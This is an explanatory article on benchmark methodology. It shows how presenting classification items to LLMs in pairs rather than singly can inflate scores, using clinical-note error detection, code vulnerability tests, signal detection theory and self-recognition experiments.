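# How pairwise framing of a classification task can inflate measured LLM performance, and what that means for benchmark design

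## The two formats and what it means for a score to be inflated

Researchers often test large language models (LLMs) on classification tasks, such as deciding whether code contains a security hole, whether a machine wrote an essay, or whether a medical record contains a mistake. These tasks can take two formats. In the single-item format, the model sees one item and says whether it belongs to the class. In the pairwise format, the model sees two items in one prompt, is told that one of them belongs to the class, and picks that one. The same model often scores higher in the pairwise format on the same material, though sometimes it scores lower. This matters because a benchmark result is usually presented as a single number, and readers can easily forget which format produced it.

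*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,848 clinical texts. Some are correct, and each of the others has one error that annotators inserted deliberately. One text describes a 35-year-old woman whose hands became painful and stiff six weeks earlier, a few days after a minor respiratory infection. X-rays show slight bone loss around one knuckle. The last line reads "Methotrexate is given," but the correct version has prednisone. Doctors prescribe both drugs for inflamed joints, so the sentence looks ordinary by itself.

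In the single-item format, the model receives one version of this note, is told that it is either correct or contains one error, and has to say which. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) use notes of this kind in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, and also require the model to quote the exact words that are wrong, or answer "no" if it cannot. So the model must check eleven sentences against each other and against what it has learned about medicine, and decide whether any of them looks wrong enough to report.

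In the pairwise format, the model is given both versions in one prompt and must pick the one that contains the error. The versions differ in one word, so the task is reduced to choosing between methotrexate and prednisone for this woman.

### What the second note adds

The most obvious difference is that the second note serves as a reference. The model can compare the two notes and find the one place where they differ, without having to search a whole note for a possible error. The reference may also compensate for limited knowledge. A model that wouldn't flag methotrexate as an error when shown it alone might still pick prednisone as the better fit when shown both.

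The tester has also told the model that exactly one note is wrong. Psychologists call this arrangement two-alternative forced choice. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) explains that participants in such an experiment must know that both kinds of stimulus are always present. They then get both right or both wrong, and cannot favour one category. A model that is confident about either note can therefore classify both. If the prednisone note is clearly right, the methotrexate note must be wrong, even if the model could not say what is wrong with it.

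Knowing the overall share of positive items is much less informative. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs whether they had written a given text, and in the single-item format told them that half of the pool was their own. This tells a model how often "yes" is correct across the whole test, but not whether it wrote the particular text it is judging.

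The model also doesn't need a threshold in the pairwise format, meaning the strength of evidence at which it switches from "no" to "yes". Suppose two models are equally good at judging which notes look worse, but one flags every slightly unusual prescription and the other flags only the glaring ones. Their yes-or-no answers will differ a great deal, because at least one has a response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the item. Both can pick the worse-looking note when asked to choose between two. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, make the same point about code, writing that ranking a vulnerable function against its repaired version requires "no threshold". Researchers who test animal hearing face this choice of format too. According to *Relating Approach-to-Target and Detection Tasks in Animal Psychoacoustics*,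 an animal in a yes-or-no task needs a criterion that suits the set of sounds in the session, while in a left-or-right task it can compare the sound at its two ears.

A side-by-side choice has its own bias, towards the candidate in a particular position, so St. Amand and colleagues present every comparison twice, with the order swapped.

A test can give a model some of these advantages without the others. Cichoń and Dmitruk also obtain a score for each function separately and then check whether the vulnerable one scored higher than its repaired version. This removes the threshold and assumes that one of the two is vulnerable, but the model never sees one function while scoring the other.

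### Two procedures called "pairwise evaluation"

St. Amand and colleagues use "pairwise" for the side-by-side format. Other authors use nearly the same term for scoring a model's separate verdicts as a pair. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a benchmark of C and C++ functions with known security flaws, along with a method they call "pair-wise evaluation". It gives credit only if the model judges both a vulnerable function and its patched version correctly. Zhang and Beheshti score clinical notes this way and also call the method pairwise evaluation, though they state that the model never sees a pair side by side.

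The side-by-side format usually makes the task easier. Scoring separate judgments in pairs makes the marking stricter without changing the task's difficulty. Here, "pairwise format" means two items in one prompt, and "pair-level scoring" means separate judgments with credit only when both in a pair are correct. The pair-correct rate is the share of pairs that earn credit.

Pair-level scoring predates both of these papers. In language processing it goes back to *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020), in which a model gets credit only if it is right on every item in a set of near-identical ones. Experimental psychologists have an equivalent, the paired A–Not A design, in which a participant judges the two members of a pair one at a time. The names have been confused before, too. Düvel and Kopiez warn that people mistake single-stimulus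 tasks for forced choice because the participant is forced to choose between two *answers*, and they cite an earlier paper by Kopiez and colleagues as their example.

Two separate yes-or-no judgments have four possible outcomes. The table shows them for the two versions of the note, with how often each would occur if the model ignored the text and flagged each note with a fixed probability p. Cichoń and Dmitruk use this hypothetical model as their baseline.

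| Methotrexate note (error) | Prednisone note (correct) | Outcome | Probability | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | cleared | pair correct | p(1 − p) | 25% | 9% |
| flagged | flagged | both flagged | p² | 25% | 81% |
| cleared | cleared | both cleared | (1 − p)² | 25% | 1% |
| cleared | flagged | reversed | p(1 − p) | 25% | 9% |

Random guessing scores 50% in the pairwise format and 25% under pair-level scoring. A score of 40% is therefore below chance in the first case and well above it in the second, so a reader who confuses the two will misjudge whether the model did better than guessing.

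The 25% baseline applies only to a model that guesses as if flipping a fair coin. A model that ignores the text and flags nine notes in ten gets 9%, and one that flags everything gets zero. Zhang and Beheshti point to a Japanese test set in which 190 of 295 notes contain errors. A model that guessed "error" at that rate would be expected to score about 22.9%. One remedy is to subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. If a model flags each note with probability p regardless of its text, both kinds of pair have probability p(1 − p), so the expected difference is zero for any p.

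Some tests combine the two formats. *TREAT* (2025), a set of coding tests, shows the model the vulnerable and patched versions of a function together but asks for a label on each, then sorts the answers into the same four outcomes. The model can compare the two versions, but it can also label both vulnerable, which a choice between them would rule out. A model that guesses will get both labels right 50% of the time if it uses the fact that exactly one function is vulnerable, and 25% of the time if it guesses each label independently.

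### The basic measures

Most single-item results come as one of a few standard measures, all of which start from the same four counts. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of notes, so 100 notes with an error and 100 without. A model judges all 200 one at a time, with these (invented) results:

| | Model flags an error | Model clears the note |
|---|---|---|
| Note contains an error | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
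| Note is correct | 60 (false positives) | 40 (true negatives) |

The next table works out the measures for this model, and for a model that flags every note.

| Measure | Definition | Example model | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all notes | 60% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (or recall) | share of error notes that the model flags | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity | share of correct notes that the model clears | 40% | 0% |
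| Balanced accuracy | average of sensitivity and specificity | 60% | 50% |
| Precision | share of flagged notes that do contain an error | 57% | 50% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flag rate | share of all notes that the model flags | 70% | 100% |

In the F1 row, the two models score the same, even though the example model can tell the two kinds of note apart to some degree and the other cannot at all. This is because F1 leaves out true negatives, so failing to clear correct notes lowers the score only indirectly. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on detecting vulnerable code, describes the same problem with 435 vulnerable and 435 patched functions. Calling all of them vulnerable yields an F1 of 0.67 and a false alarm on every patched function.

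Accuracy has its own trap when one class is rare. The full PrimeVul test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 benign ones. A model that clears everything is 97.3% accurate and finds nothing. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, since it is right on all of one class and none of the other. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a paper on whether LLMs recognise their own code, uses balanced accuracy for this reason: its chance level stays at 50% regardless of response bias. That makes it the more natural single-item figure to set beside a pairwise accuracy, whose chance level is also 50%. It does not make the two formats equivalent, because a badly placed threshold can still drag a capable model's balanced accuracy down. (The measures d′ and AUC describe how well a model separates the classes at any threshold.)

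These figures limit the pair-correct rate but don't determine it. The example model flags 80 of the 100 error notes and clears 40 of the 100 correct ones. It can get at most 40 pairs right, because getting a pair right requires clearing its correct note. Zhang and Beheshti prove that, in general, the rate never exceeds the smaller of sensitivity and specificity. The model must also get at least 20 pairs right, because 80 and 40 add up to 20 more than the 100 pairs. If its verdicts on the two notes in a pair were independent, the expected number would be 100 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 pairs. Finding the actual number requires matching the individual verdicts by pair.

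### Matched pairs, random pairs and larger sets

The methotrexate and prednisone notes are a matched pair because they differ only in the property under test. Ding and colleagues, for example, keep only pairs of functions that share at least 80% of their text. A random pair is one positive and one negative item drawn independently, such as the methotrexate note and a correct note about another patient's pneumonia.

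MEDEC can be used for both formats. For one part, annotators took questions from medical board exams and wrote the right answer into one version of the text and a wrong answer into another. For the other part, medical students altered 244 of 488 real hospital notes and left the rest unchanged, so the altered and unaltered notes concern different cases. The pairs in the exam part are not labelled, so Zhang and Beheshti had to rebuild them by word overlap, and found a partner for 286 of the 311 error notes in the test set.

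The effect of using matched pairs depends on the procedure. When the model sees both notes side by side, a matched pair lets it ignore everything they share and focus on the edit, which helps a lot if it has the relevant medical knowledge. Matching also exposes any trace the editing left behind, and a model could use such a contrastive shortcut without any medical knowledge. A random pair has no single difference to focus on. The correct pneumonia note is little use as a reference for judging the note about a woman with sore hands, although the model can still rely on exactly one note being wrong and still needs no threshold. Under pair-level scoring, matching makes the task harder. The two notes look almost the same, so a model that reacts to their shared content gives both the same verdict and gets no credit for the pair.

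The pairwise format is multiple choice with two candidates. When one of K candidates is right, a random guess has a 1/K chance of being correct. One MEDEC text, about a newborn with an injured collarbone, comes from an exam question with six options, including surgery, physical therapy and the right answer, pinning the baby's sleeve to the shirt. A guesser would have a 17% chance of answering the exam question correctly. Writing a treatment into a note as something the staff did turns the exam question into a yes-or-no question that doesn't show the alternatives.

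In group comparison, the model scores or ranks a whole set. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) distinguish scoring each candidate on its own from scoring it in view of the others, and give an example where only the second can work. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, but replacing the 8 with a 1 changes it to 2. A model that scores each number separately gives 2 and 5 the same scores both times, so it must be wrong once. Finding the median requires comparison, but whether a note contains an error does not depend on any other note.

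### When a score is inflated

If a model picks out the erroneous note in 90 of 100 matched pairs, 90% is an accurate record of what happened. The score can be inflated only relative to a claim that someone bases on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) take this view of benchmarks in general in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. Borrowing from the theory of psychological testing, they treat validity as a property of how people interpret or use a score. They set out four steps: stating the inference, listing the conditions under which it would hold, gathering evidence for and against those conditions, and narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports.

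Suppose a hospital infers from a pairwise score that "this model will catch errors in 90% of the faulty notes that our hospital files". For that to be true, the model would have to find the suspicious sentence without a second version to point to it, judge that sentence without an alternative beside it, and use a threshold that suits the hospital's notes. The pairwise test doesn't directly measure any of these abilities, and it doesn't count false alarms, which the hospital would also need to know about. The test also supplies a corrected version of each note, which the hospital doesn't have for new notes.

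A pairwise score is inflated when someone reads it as evidence of how well a model judges items one at a time, and the model does worse at that than the score suggests. The same 90% can be accurate for a comparative use. For example, a clinic whose software drafts two versions of every note, and wants to file the better one, has a question much like the test's. The clinic would still need to check whether exactly one draft is wrong, as in the test, since both may be wrong.

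Düvel and Kopiez apply similar reasoning to a study of guitar sound. A listener who wonders whether a recording used a real amplifier or a digital imitation normally hears only that recording, not both versions of the piece. They conclude that a listening test should present one recording at a time. They add that comparing several samples may be closer to ordinary life for taste or touch.

On this definition, inflation differs from the format gain, which is pairwise accuracy minus single-item accuracy for the same model on the same items. A large format gain misleads nobody if everyone involved wants to know how well the model compares items. The single-item score is also not always the right one to use. A model may separate bad notes from good ones quite well and still flag nearly every note. Its low single-item accuracy is then the right figure for a hospital that plans to use the model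 unchanged, but it understates what an engineer could achieve by moving the threshold.

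## What probability theory predicts

Signal detection theory quantifies these effects. Radar researchers did much of the early work, since radar operators have to decide whether a faint blip is an aircraft or noise. Psychologists began using the theory in the 1950s for experiments on seeing and hearing, and David Green and John Swets presented it in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966).

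The theory assumes that a single number can represent the evidence each item gives the observer. For a clinical note, the number is how wrong the note looks. Notes with errors look more wrong on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct notes describe odd treatments and some errors look routine. In the simplest version, the evidence in the two groups follows normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same standard deviation. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"). It is also called sensitivity, which is confusing because sensitivity also means recall.

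### One note or two

We can scale the evidence so that correct notes average 0, the standard deviation is 1, and notes with errors average d′. In the single-item format, the model flags a note if its evidence is above a threshold. If half of the notes contain errors, the best threshold is halfway between the averages, at d′/2. The model then classifies either kind of note correctly with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

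In the pairwise task, the model sees a random pair, a faulty note and a correct one, and picks the note with more evidence. It is right whenever the faulty note's evidence minus the correct note's is above zero. This difference has a mean of d′. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because the notes vary independently, so its standard deviation is √2. The model is therefore right with probability Φ(d′/√2).

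| d′ | One note, best threshold | Random pair | Format gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% | 4 |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 7 |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 8 |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 5 |

With the same medical knowledge, the model does better in the third column than in the second because it has two pieces of evidence about one question, and their random variation partly cancels out, as it does in an average of two measurements. The two possible arrangements (error in the first note or in the second) are 2d′ apart on a scale whose standard deviation is √2. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives √2 × d′, so psychologists speak of a √2 advantage for forced choice.

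The gain peaks at 8.3 points, when d′ is about 1.7, and shrinks towards zero for models that are nearly useless or nearly perfect. A format gain of 20 points therefore needs some further explanation.

### The area under the curve

Accuracy on random pairs also equals a measure of performance on single items, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, a tester gradually lowers the threshold for flagging a note from very high to very low and, at each setting, plots the share of faulty notes flagged against the share of correct notes flagged. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that can't tell the classes apart and 1 for one that separates them perfectly.

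If a model scores each note separately and picks the higher-scoring note in a pair, its accuracy on random pairs of one faulty and one correct note equals its AUC. The horizontal axis of the ROC curve goes through the correct notes one at a time, from most to least suspicious. The curve's height at each correct note is the share of faulty notes that score higher than it. The area under the curve is the average of these heights, which is the probability that a random faulty note outscores a random correct one.

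This argument does not require a normal distribution. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, emphasise this point and credit the result to Green and Swets. They illustrate it with one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Pairing each of the 51 abnormal scans with each of the 58 normal ones gives 2,958 pairs. If a tie counts as half, the abnormal scan got the higher rating in 2,642 pairs, or 89%.

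The same ratings score lower when converted to yes-or-no verdicts. The best cutoff treats ratings of 4 and 5 as "abnormal", which correctly classifies 44 of the 51 abnormal scans and 45 of the 58 normal ones, for a balanced accuracy of 82%. The reader rated every scan once and never compared two, so the difference between 82% and 89% comes entirely from how the score is calculated.

### A misplaced threshold

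The calculations so far assume that the single-item model uses the best possible threshold, but real models often don't. When d′ = 1, the best threshold is 0.5. If the threshold is one unit too high, at 1.5, the model flags only 31% of faulty notes, along with 7% of correct ones, and its balanced accuracy falls from 69% to 62%. Its accuracy on random pairs is still 76%, because choosing the more suspicious note doesn't involve a threshold, so the format gain doubles from 7 points to 14. A threshold one unit too low also gives 62%, but the model then flags 93% of faulty notes and 69% of correct ones. If the threshold is two units off in either direction, balanced accuracy is 53%, barely above chance.

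Errors of roughly this size occur in practice. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) examined a benchmark that tests whether LLMs call a software tool at the right times. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. On a sample of 600 examples, gemma-2-9b's threshold for calling the tool was 0.78 standard deviations too high.

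Dong and colleagues also built a test of 1,880 questions about whether a tool would help in some physical situation. A humidifier helps in a very dry room but is a bad idea in a dangerously wet one, so a model can't answer from its knowledge of humidifiers alone. The researchers could determine the threshold well for 21 models answering without extended reasoning, and 18 of these answered "yes" too rarely. Model size didn't explain this, since two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, fell on opposite sides of the ideal threshold.

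Part of the problem can be a bias toward the word "no" itself. When the researchers reversed the question, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, they found that four of the 16 models they tested had a strong preference for answering "no" and an otherwise nearly neutral threshold. A pairwise question avoids this bias too, since neither answer is "no".

The same work supports treating d′ and the threshold as separate quantities. The researchers shifted models' thresholds by adding a vector to their internal activations, then trained models to imitate their own shifted versions. Thresholds moved without a significant change in d′.

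If a bad threshold causes a low single-item score, fixing the threshold should recover much of the loss. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) tried something close to this in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*. They had LLMs compare items two at a time, turned the wins and losses into ratings with the Elo system from chess, and then looked for the best cutoff on the ratings. On a set of claims about clinical trials, the small model Llama-3.2-3B called about three-quarters of the claims true when it judged them singly. It identified 98% of the true claims, but only 34% of its "true" labels were correct, and its accuracy was 49%. Using ratings and a cutoff raised its accuracy to 82%. GPT-4o-mini, whose errors were better balanced to begin with, rose only from 83% to 87%.

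The jump in accuracy from 49% to 82% overstates the effect of the threshold alone, because each claim went through several comparisons, which give more evidence than one judgment, and the researchers used the correct labels to pick the best cutoff. Accuracy is also a lenient measure here. The published precision and recall imply that about 26% of the claims were true, so answering "false" every time would have scored about 74%.

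### Why matched pairs add much more

The two versions of a note in a matched pair share anything that makes the note look odd for reasons unrelated to the error, such as a rare illness or an unusual combination of drugs. If these features raise a model's estimate that one version contains an error, they will raise its estimate for the other too. This can lead the model to misjudge a single note, but it doesn't affect which version the model picks when it compares the two.

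To work this out, split the evidence for a note into three parts:

- a class effect Δ, which is present only if the note contains an error;
- variation that the two versions share, with standard deviation σc;
- independent noise, which differs even between versions of one note, with standard deviation σe.

Both kinds of variation affect the evidence from a single note. Its total standard deviation is √(σc² + σe²), so d′ = Δ/√(σc² + σe²), and the earlier formulas apply. In a matched pair, subtracting one note's evidence from the other's removes the shared part, leaving a difference with mean Δ and standard deviation √2 × σe.

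The table uses Δ = 1, σc = 2 and σe = 0.5, which makes the shared variation large compared with the effect of an error.

| Format | Probability of being right | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One note, best threshold | Φ(Δ / 2√(σc² + σe²)) | Φ(0.24) = 60% |
| Random pair | Φ(Δ / √(2(σc² + σe²))) | Φ(0.34) = 63% |
| Matched pair | Φ(Δ / (√2 × σe)) | Φ(1.41) = 92% |

The classifier and the evidence are the same in every row. Showing a second, unrelated note raises accuracy by about 4 points, and matching the notes raises it by another 29. If the independent noise were zero, accuracy on matched pairs would reach 100% while accuracy on single notes stayed at 60%. A classifier can therefore score perfectly on matched pairs and still be of little use on single notes.

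Matching helps more when the evidence for the two notes is more strongly correlated. If ρ is that correlation (leaving aside the class effect), accuracy in pairs is Φ(d′/√(2(1 − ρ))). In the example, ρ is 0.94. For the same d′, a ρ of 0.5 would give 69% accuracy, and 0.8 would give 78%. Ding and colleagues' rule that paired functions must share at least 80% of their text doesn't determine ρ, because a model could react strongly to the part that differs.

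None of this requires the model to see both notes at once, because comparing two separate scores, as Cichoń and Dmitruk do, cancels the shared variation just as well. AUC equals pairwise accuracy only when the pairs are random. This classifier would have an AUC of 0.63 over all combinations of faulty and correct notes, even though it ranks 92% of matched pairs correctly.

The 92% is still evidence that the error moves the model's assessment in the right direction fairly reliably. But the hospital from the previous section has only one version of a new note, so it has no second assessment to subtract.

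Suppose the hospital runs this classifier on 10,000 notes, 1% of which contain an error. At the best threshold for a balanced test, the classifier flags 60 of the 100 faulty notes and about 4,000 of the 9,900 correct ones. Its precision is therefore about 1.5%, compared with 1% for picking notes at random. If the hospital had taken 92% to mean that the classifier flags 92% of faulty notes and clears 92% of correct ones, it would have expected about 870 flagged notes, 92 of them faulty, which is a precision of about 11%.

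Raising the threshold doesn't make the classifier useful. If the hospital accepts false alarms on only 1% of correct notes, it still gets 99 false alarms and catches about 3 of the 100 errors.

### When evidence is all or nothing

The bell curves assume that evidence comes in degrees, but a model's evidence that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy may be all-or-nothing. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether human memory is graded or all-or-nothing. *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* raises the possibility that the answer depends on the material and on whether the test is yes-or-no or forced choice.

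Suppose a model recognises the class of any item with probability q and otherwise guesses. On single items, it is right with probability q + (1 − q)/2. In a pair, recognising either item is enough, since exactly one is positive. The model has to guess only if it recognises neither, which has probability (1 − q)², so it is right with probability 1 − (1 − q)²/2. At q = 0.4 it scores 70% on single items and 82% in pairs.

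Now suppose the model can recognise only positive items. This is plausible for errors, since a serious mistake can be obvious while nothing about a correct note proves that it is correct. The best single-item strategy is to flag the errors it recognises and clear everything else. It then catches 40% of faulty notes and clears all correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 70%. In a pair, it recognises the faulty note 40% of the time and guesses otherwise, which also gives an accuracy of 70%. Pairing does not raise the score because the correct note gives the model no information.

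| Kind of evidence | One item, best strategy | Random pair |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, positives only | 70% | 70% |
| Normal distributions, d′ ≈ 1.05 | 70% | 77% |
| All or nothing, both classes | 70% | 82% |

A positives-only model can still show a format gain if it uses a poor strategy on single items. If it guesses at random whenever it recognises nothing, its balanced accuracy drops to 60%, and the pairwise format seems to add 10 points.

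The first and last rows are the limits of what is possible. Let B be a model's balanced accuracy at its best threshold. At any threshold, the share of positives it flags exceeds the share of negatives it flags by at most 2B − 1, so its ROC curve can't rise more than 2B − 1 above the diagonal. Accuracy in random pairs equals the area under that curve, so it can't exceed 1 − 2(1 − B)², which is 82% when B is 70%. It also can't fall below B, provided that a higher score always means that an item is more likely to be positive.

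The largest possible gain is 12.5 points, at B = 75%. This holds however the evidence is distributed, as long as the pairs are random and the model scores each candidate independently before comparing them. If a model gains more than this on random pairs, either its single-item threshold was bad or it scores a candidate differently when the other one is present.

LLMs may sometimes be closer to the all-or-nothing picture. In Dong and colleagues' test, models said "yes" much more often once a tool stopped making the situation worse, but none said "yes" reliably more often to a tool that helped a lot than to one that helped a little. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test's scale measures how much the tool helps, and a small benefit can be just as obvious as a large one.

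### How well the assumptions hold

Psychologists have tested the √2 relation on people since the 1960s, and they agree on its direction. *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory* (Jang, Wixted and Huber, 2009) reports that people reliably do better in forced choice, all else being equal. The exact size of the advantage is much less certain. According to Hanley and McNeil, an early memory experiment by Green and Moses (1966) confirmed that the area under the curve matches accuracy in forced choice. But Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) re-analysed 17 experiments from three laboratories, ran a new one, and reached a very different conclusion in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*.

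In a new experiment by Yeshurun and colleagues, people saw two displays in succession, with the same timing whether they chose between them or gave a yes-or-no answer about each. The researchers rejected the √2 advantage for their data. They also found little support for the more general beliefs that forced choice is free of bias and that the format leaves sensitivity unchanged.

Some memory studies find a larger advantage for forced choice than the theory predicts. In *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences*, younger adults said "yes" to 80% of the items they had seen and 35% of those they hadn't. These rates give a d′ of 1.23, which predicts 81% correct in forced choice, but the participants scored 84%. The gap is small, and group averages needn't follow a formula for individuals. *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic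 Retrieval Processes Contribute to Age-Related Increases* also reports that younger and older adults did better in forced choice, even after the researchers converted both scores to d′.

Such misses occur partly because the two distributions often have different widths. Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues (2002) concluded in *Separating sensitivity from response bias* that the traditional theory distorts estimates of memory accuracy, and that accuracy was the same in both formats once they used a model with two memory processes. Jang and colleagues compared several theories on data from both formats and preferred a simpler change, which kept the bell curves but allowed evidence to vary more for previously seen items than for new ones.

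LLMs show the same asymmetry more strongly. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) asked three LLMs factual questions and used the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. This evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. For Mistral-7B at a standard setting, the standard deviation for right answers was about 1.75 times that for wrong answers.

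With this ratio, the format gain drops from 7 points to 4. A model that is right on 76% of random pairs can get 72% on single items at its best threshold, compared with 69% if the widths were equal.

Cacioli also compared these estimates with a test that offered four possible answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose correctly 97.5% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 3.31, while the single-answer data gave a comparable measure of only 1.39. This gap is weak evidence against the theory because the two tests differed in more than format. The LLM produced the wrong answers in the single-answer test, while the researcher supplied them in the four-answer test. The automatic marking of single answers also counted many right ones as wrong (a missed-match rate of 30%), which lowers that estimate, and d′ is hard to estimate from scores so near 100%.

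The derivations also assume that the model doesn't favour the first or second position. If d′ = 1 and the model adds one unit of evidence to whichever candidate comes first, it is right 92% of the time when the positive item is first and 50% when it is second. Showing every pair in both orders, as St. Amand and colleagues do, prevents the bias from raising the score, but average accuracy is still only 71%, so most of the gain over a single item is lost. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks (2011)* re-analyses published experiments and finds that order effects are strong and prevalent in people too. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* gives the same 76% for d′ = 1 as the formula above, provided the observer has no such preference.

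The last assumption is that the observer assigns a number to each candidate and picks the candidate with the larger one. An observer could instead reach a yes-or-no verdict on each candidate, pick the one that gets a yes if the verdicts differ, and guess if they agree. It would be right whenever it flags only the positive item, and half the time, on average, when the verdicts agree. Its pairwise accuracy would then equal its balanced accuracy on single items, so the format gain would be zero however badly the threshold was set.

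Pritchett and Murray (2015), in *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks*, found a way to check which rule people follow. They used about 10,000 choices per person to work out which parts of an image influenced the choices, and from that estimated the evidence from each candidate on every trial. The subtraction rule fitted well for three people who judged whether a black or a white disk had come first. Nine other people picked the brighter of two disks side by side, and none of the standard rules fitted their choices. These people needed a bigger difference to choose reliably when the evidence for both disks was weak, perhaps because they were also responding to noise elsewhere in the image.

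An LLM with both versions of a note in its prompt can find the one word that differs and judge only whether methotrexate or prednisone suits this patient, without forming an overall impression of either note. None of these rules describes that strategy, so an LLM that uses it could be much more or less accurate than its scores for single notes would predict.

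## Experiments that run one task in both formats

In theory, the pairwise format should raise scores by a few points on random pairs, and by much more when the two items in each pair closely match or the model has a bad threshold. Researchers have tested the same models on the same material in both formats in at least three areas: LLMs recognising their own writing, LLMs looking for cheating in records of coding work, and video models spotting physically impossible events. The gains range from below zero to 39 points.

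### Recognising their own writing

St. Amand and colleagues gave 21 LLMs 250 prompts of four kinds: how-to articles to summarize, everyday chatbot requests, questions on sensitive subjects, and programming problems. Each model then had to tell its own answers from the other models' answers. Thirteen models took every variant of the test.

The model received each request with two answers in the pairwise format and with one in the single-item format. The single-item score is balanced accuracy, so a model that labels every answer as not its own gets 50%.

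When the texts were presented in pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right at least about 80% of the time on all four kinds of text, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on the summaries. On single texts, most models scored close to 50%, but Claude Opus 4.1 did well on everything except code, and GPT-4.1 did well on all four kinds.

The format also changed which LLM ranked best at recognising itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on pairs but eighth on single texts, and Qwen 3.0 80B fell from third to twelfth.

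Some models did worse in the pairwise format. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50% on several kinds of text. A model that can't recognise its own writing should score about 50%, so these models must have detected some difference between the two answers but tended to choose the wrong one.

### The quality heuristic

The likely explanation is that models pick the better answer and identify it as their own, which St. Amand and colleagues call the quality heuristic. A strong model that follows it will seem good at recognising its own answers, because they are usually better, while a weak model will keep choosing its rival's.

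In the first of two tests, the researchers compared accuracy with the models' ratings on Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Models scored nearly perfectly against much weaker writers and below chance against stronger ones. The rating gap explained 23% to 34% of the variation in a model's accuracy on a given kind of text.

The models also answered a second question, with almost the same wording, about which answer was better. In pairs, the results for the two questions were very similar. A model's rate of preferring its own answers accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in its recognition accuracy (R²), depending on the kind of text. On single texts, where the second question was whether the answer met the model's own standards, the range was 4% to 75%.

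The rating gap explained a similar share of the variation in both formats, which suggests that models use the quality heuristic in both. The weaker correlation for single texts does not show that models rely on something else there, because single-text scores are bunched near 50% and a correlation is weaker when one of the measures hardly varies.

A calculation shows why the same heuristic produces more extreme scores when answers are shown in pairs. Suppose a model judges only quality, and its own answers are one standard deviation better or worse than the other writer's.

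| Format | Own answers better | Own answers worse |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 76% | 24% |
| Single text, threshold halfway between the averages | 69% | 31% |
| Single text, threshold two units higher | 53% | 47% |

In the last row, the model hardly ever accepts a text as its own. Giving nearly the same answer to every text pulls its score towards 50%, whether it would otherwise be higher or lower, so a weak model can do better on single texts than on pairs. St. Amand and colleagues explain most of the negative format gains this way.

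In the actual data, a 100-point rating advantage over the other writer raised accuracy by about 15 points in pairs and 6 points on single texts. Part of this difference arises because half of a single-text score comes from the model's verdicts on its own answers, which don't depend on who the other writer is. After allowing for this, the researchers found that accuracy in pairs was about 1.3 times as sensitive to the rating advantage as accuracy on single texts.

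A pairwise score therefore depends heavily on which other models are in the test. Adding a few models that write poorly would raise Claude Opus 4.1's score without any change in the model. The same effect makes self-recognition appear to increase with general ability. In the pairwise format, the correlation between a model's Arena rating and its accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.80. Among models within 20 rating points of each other, it was between 0.03 and 0.27, though few comparisons met that condition.

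### What remains at equal quality

To separate recognition from quality, the researchers fitted a line to the results and used it to estimate each model's accuracy against a writer with the same rating. The next table gives some of these estimates. Its last column shows the accuracy expected on random pairs if the model had used its best threshold, calculated by applying the formula from the previous section to the single-text score.

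| Model | Single text | Pair | Pair accuracy predicted from single text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 51% | 78% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 75% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 52% | 59% |
| Average of 23 configurations | 54% | 60% | 56% |

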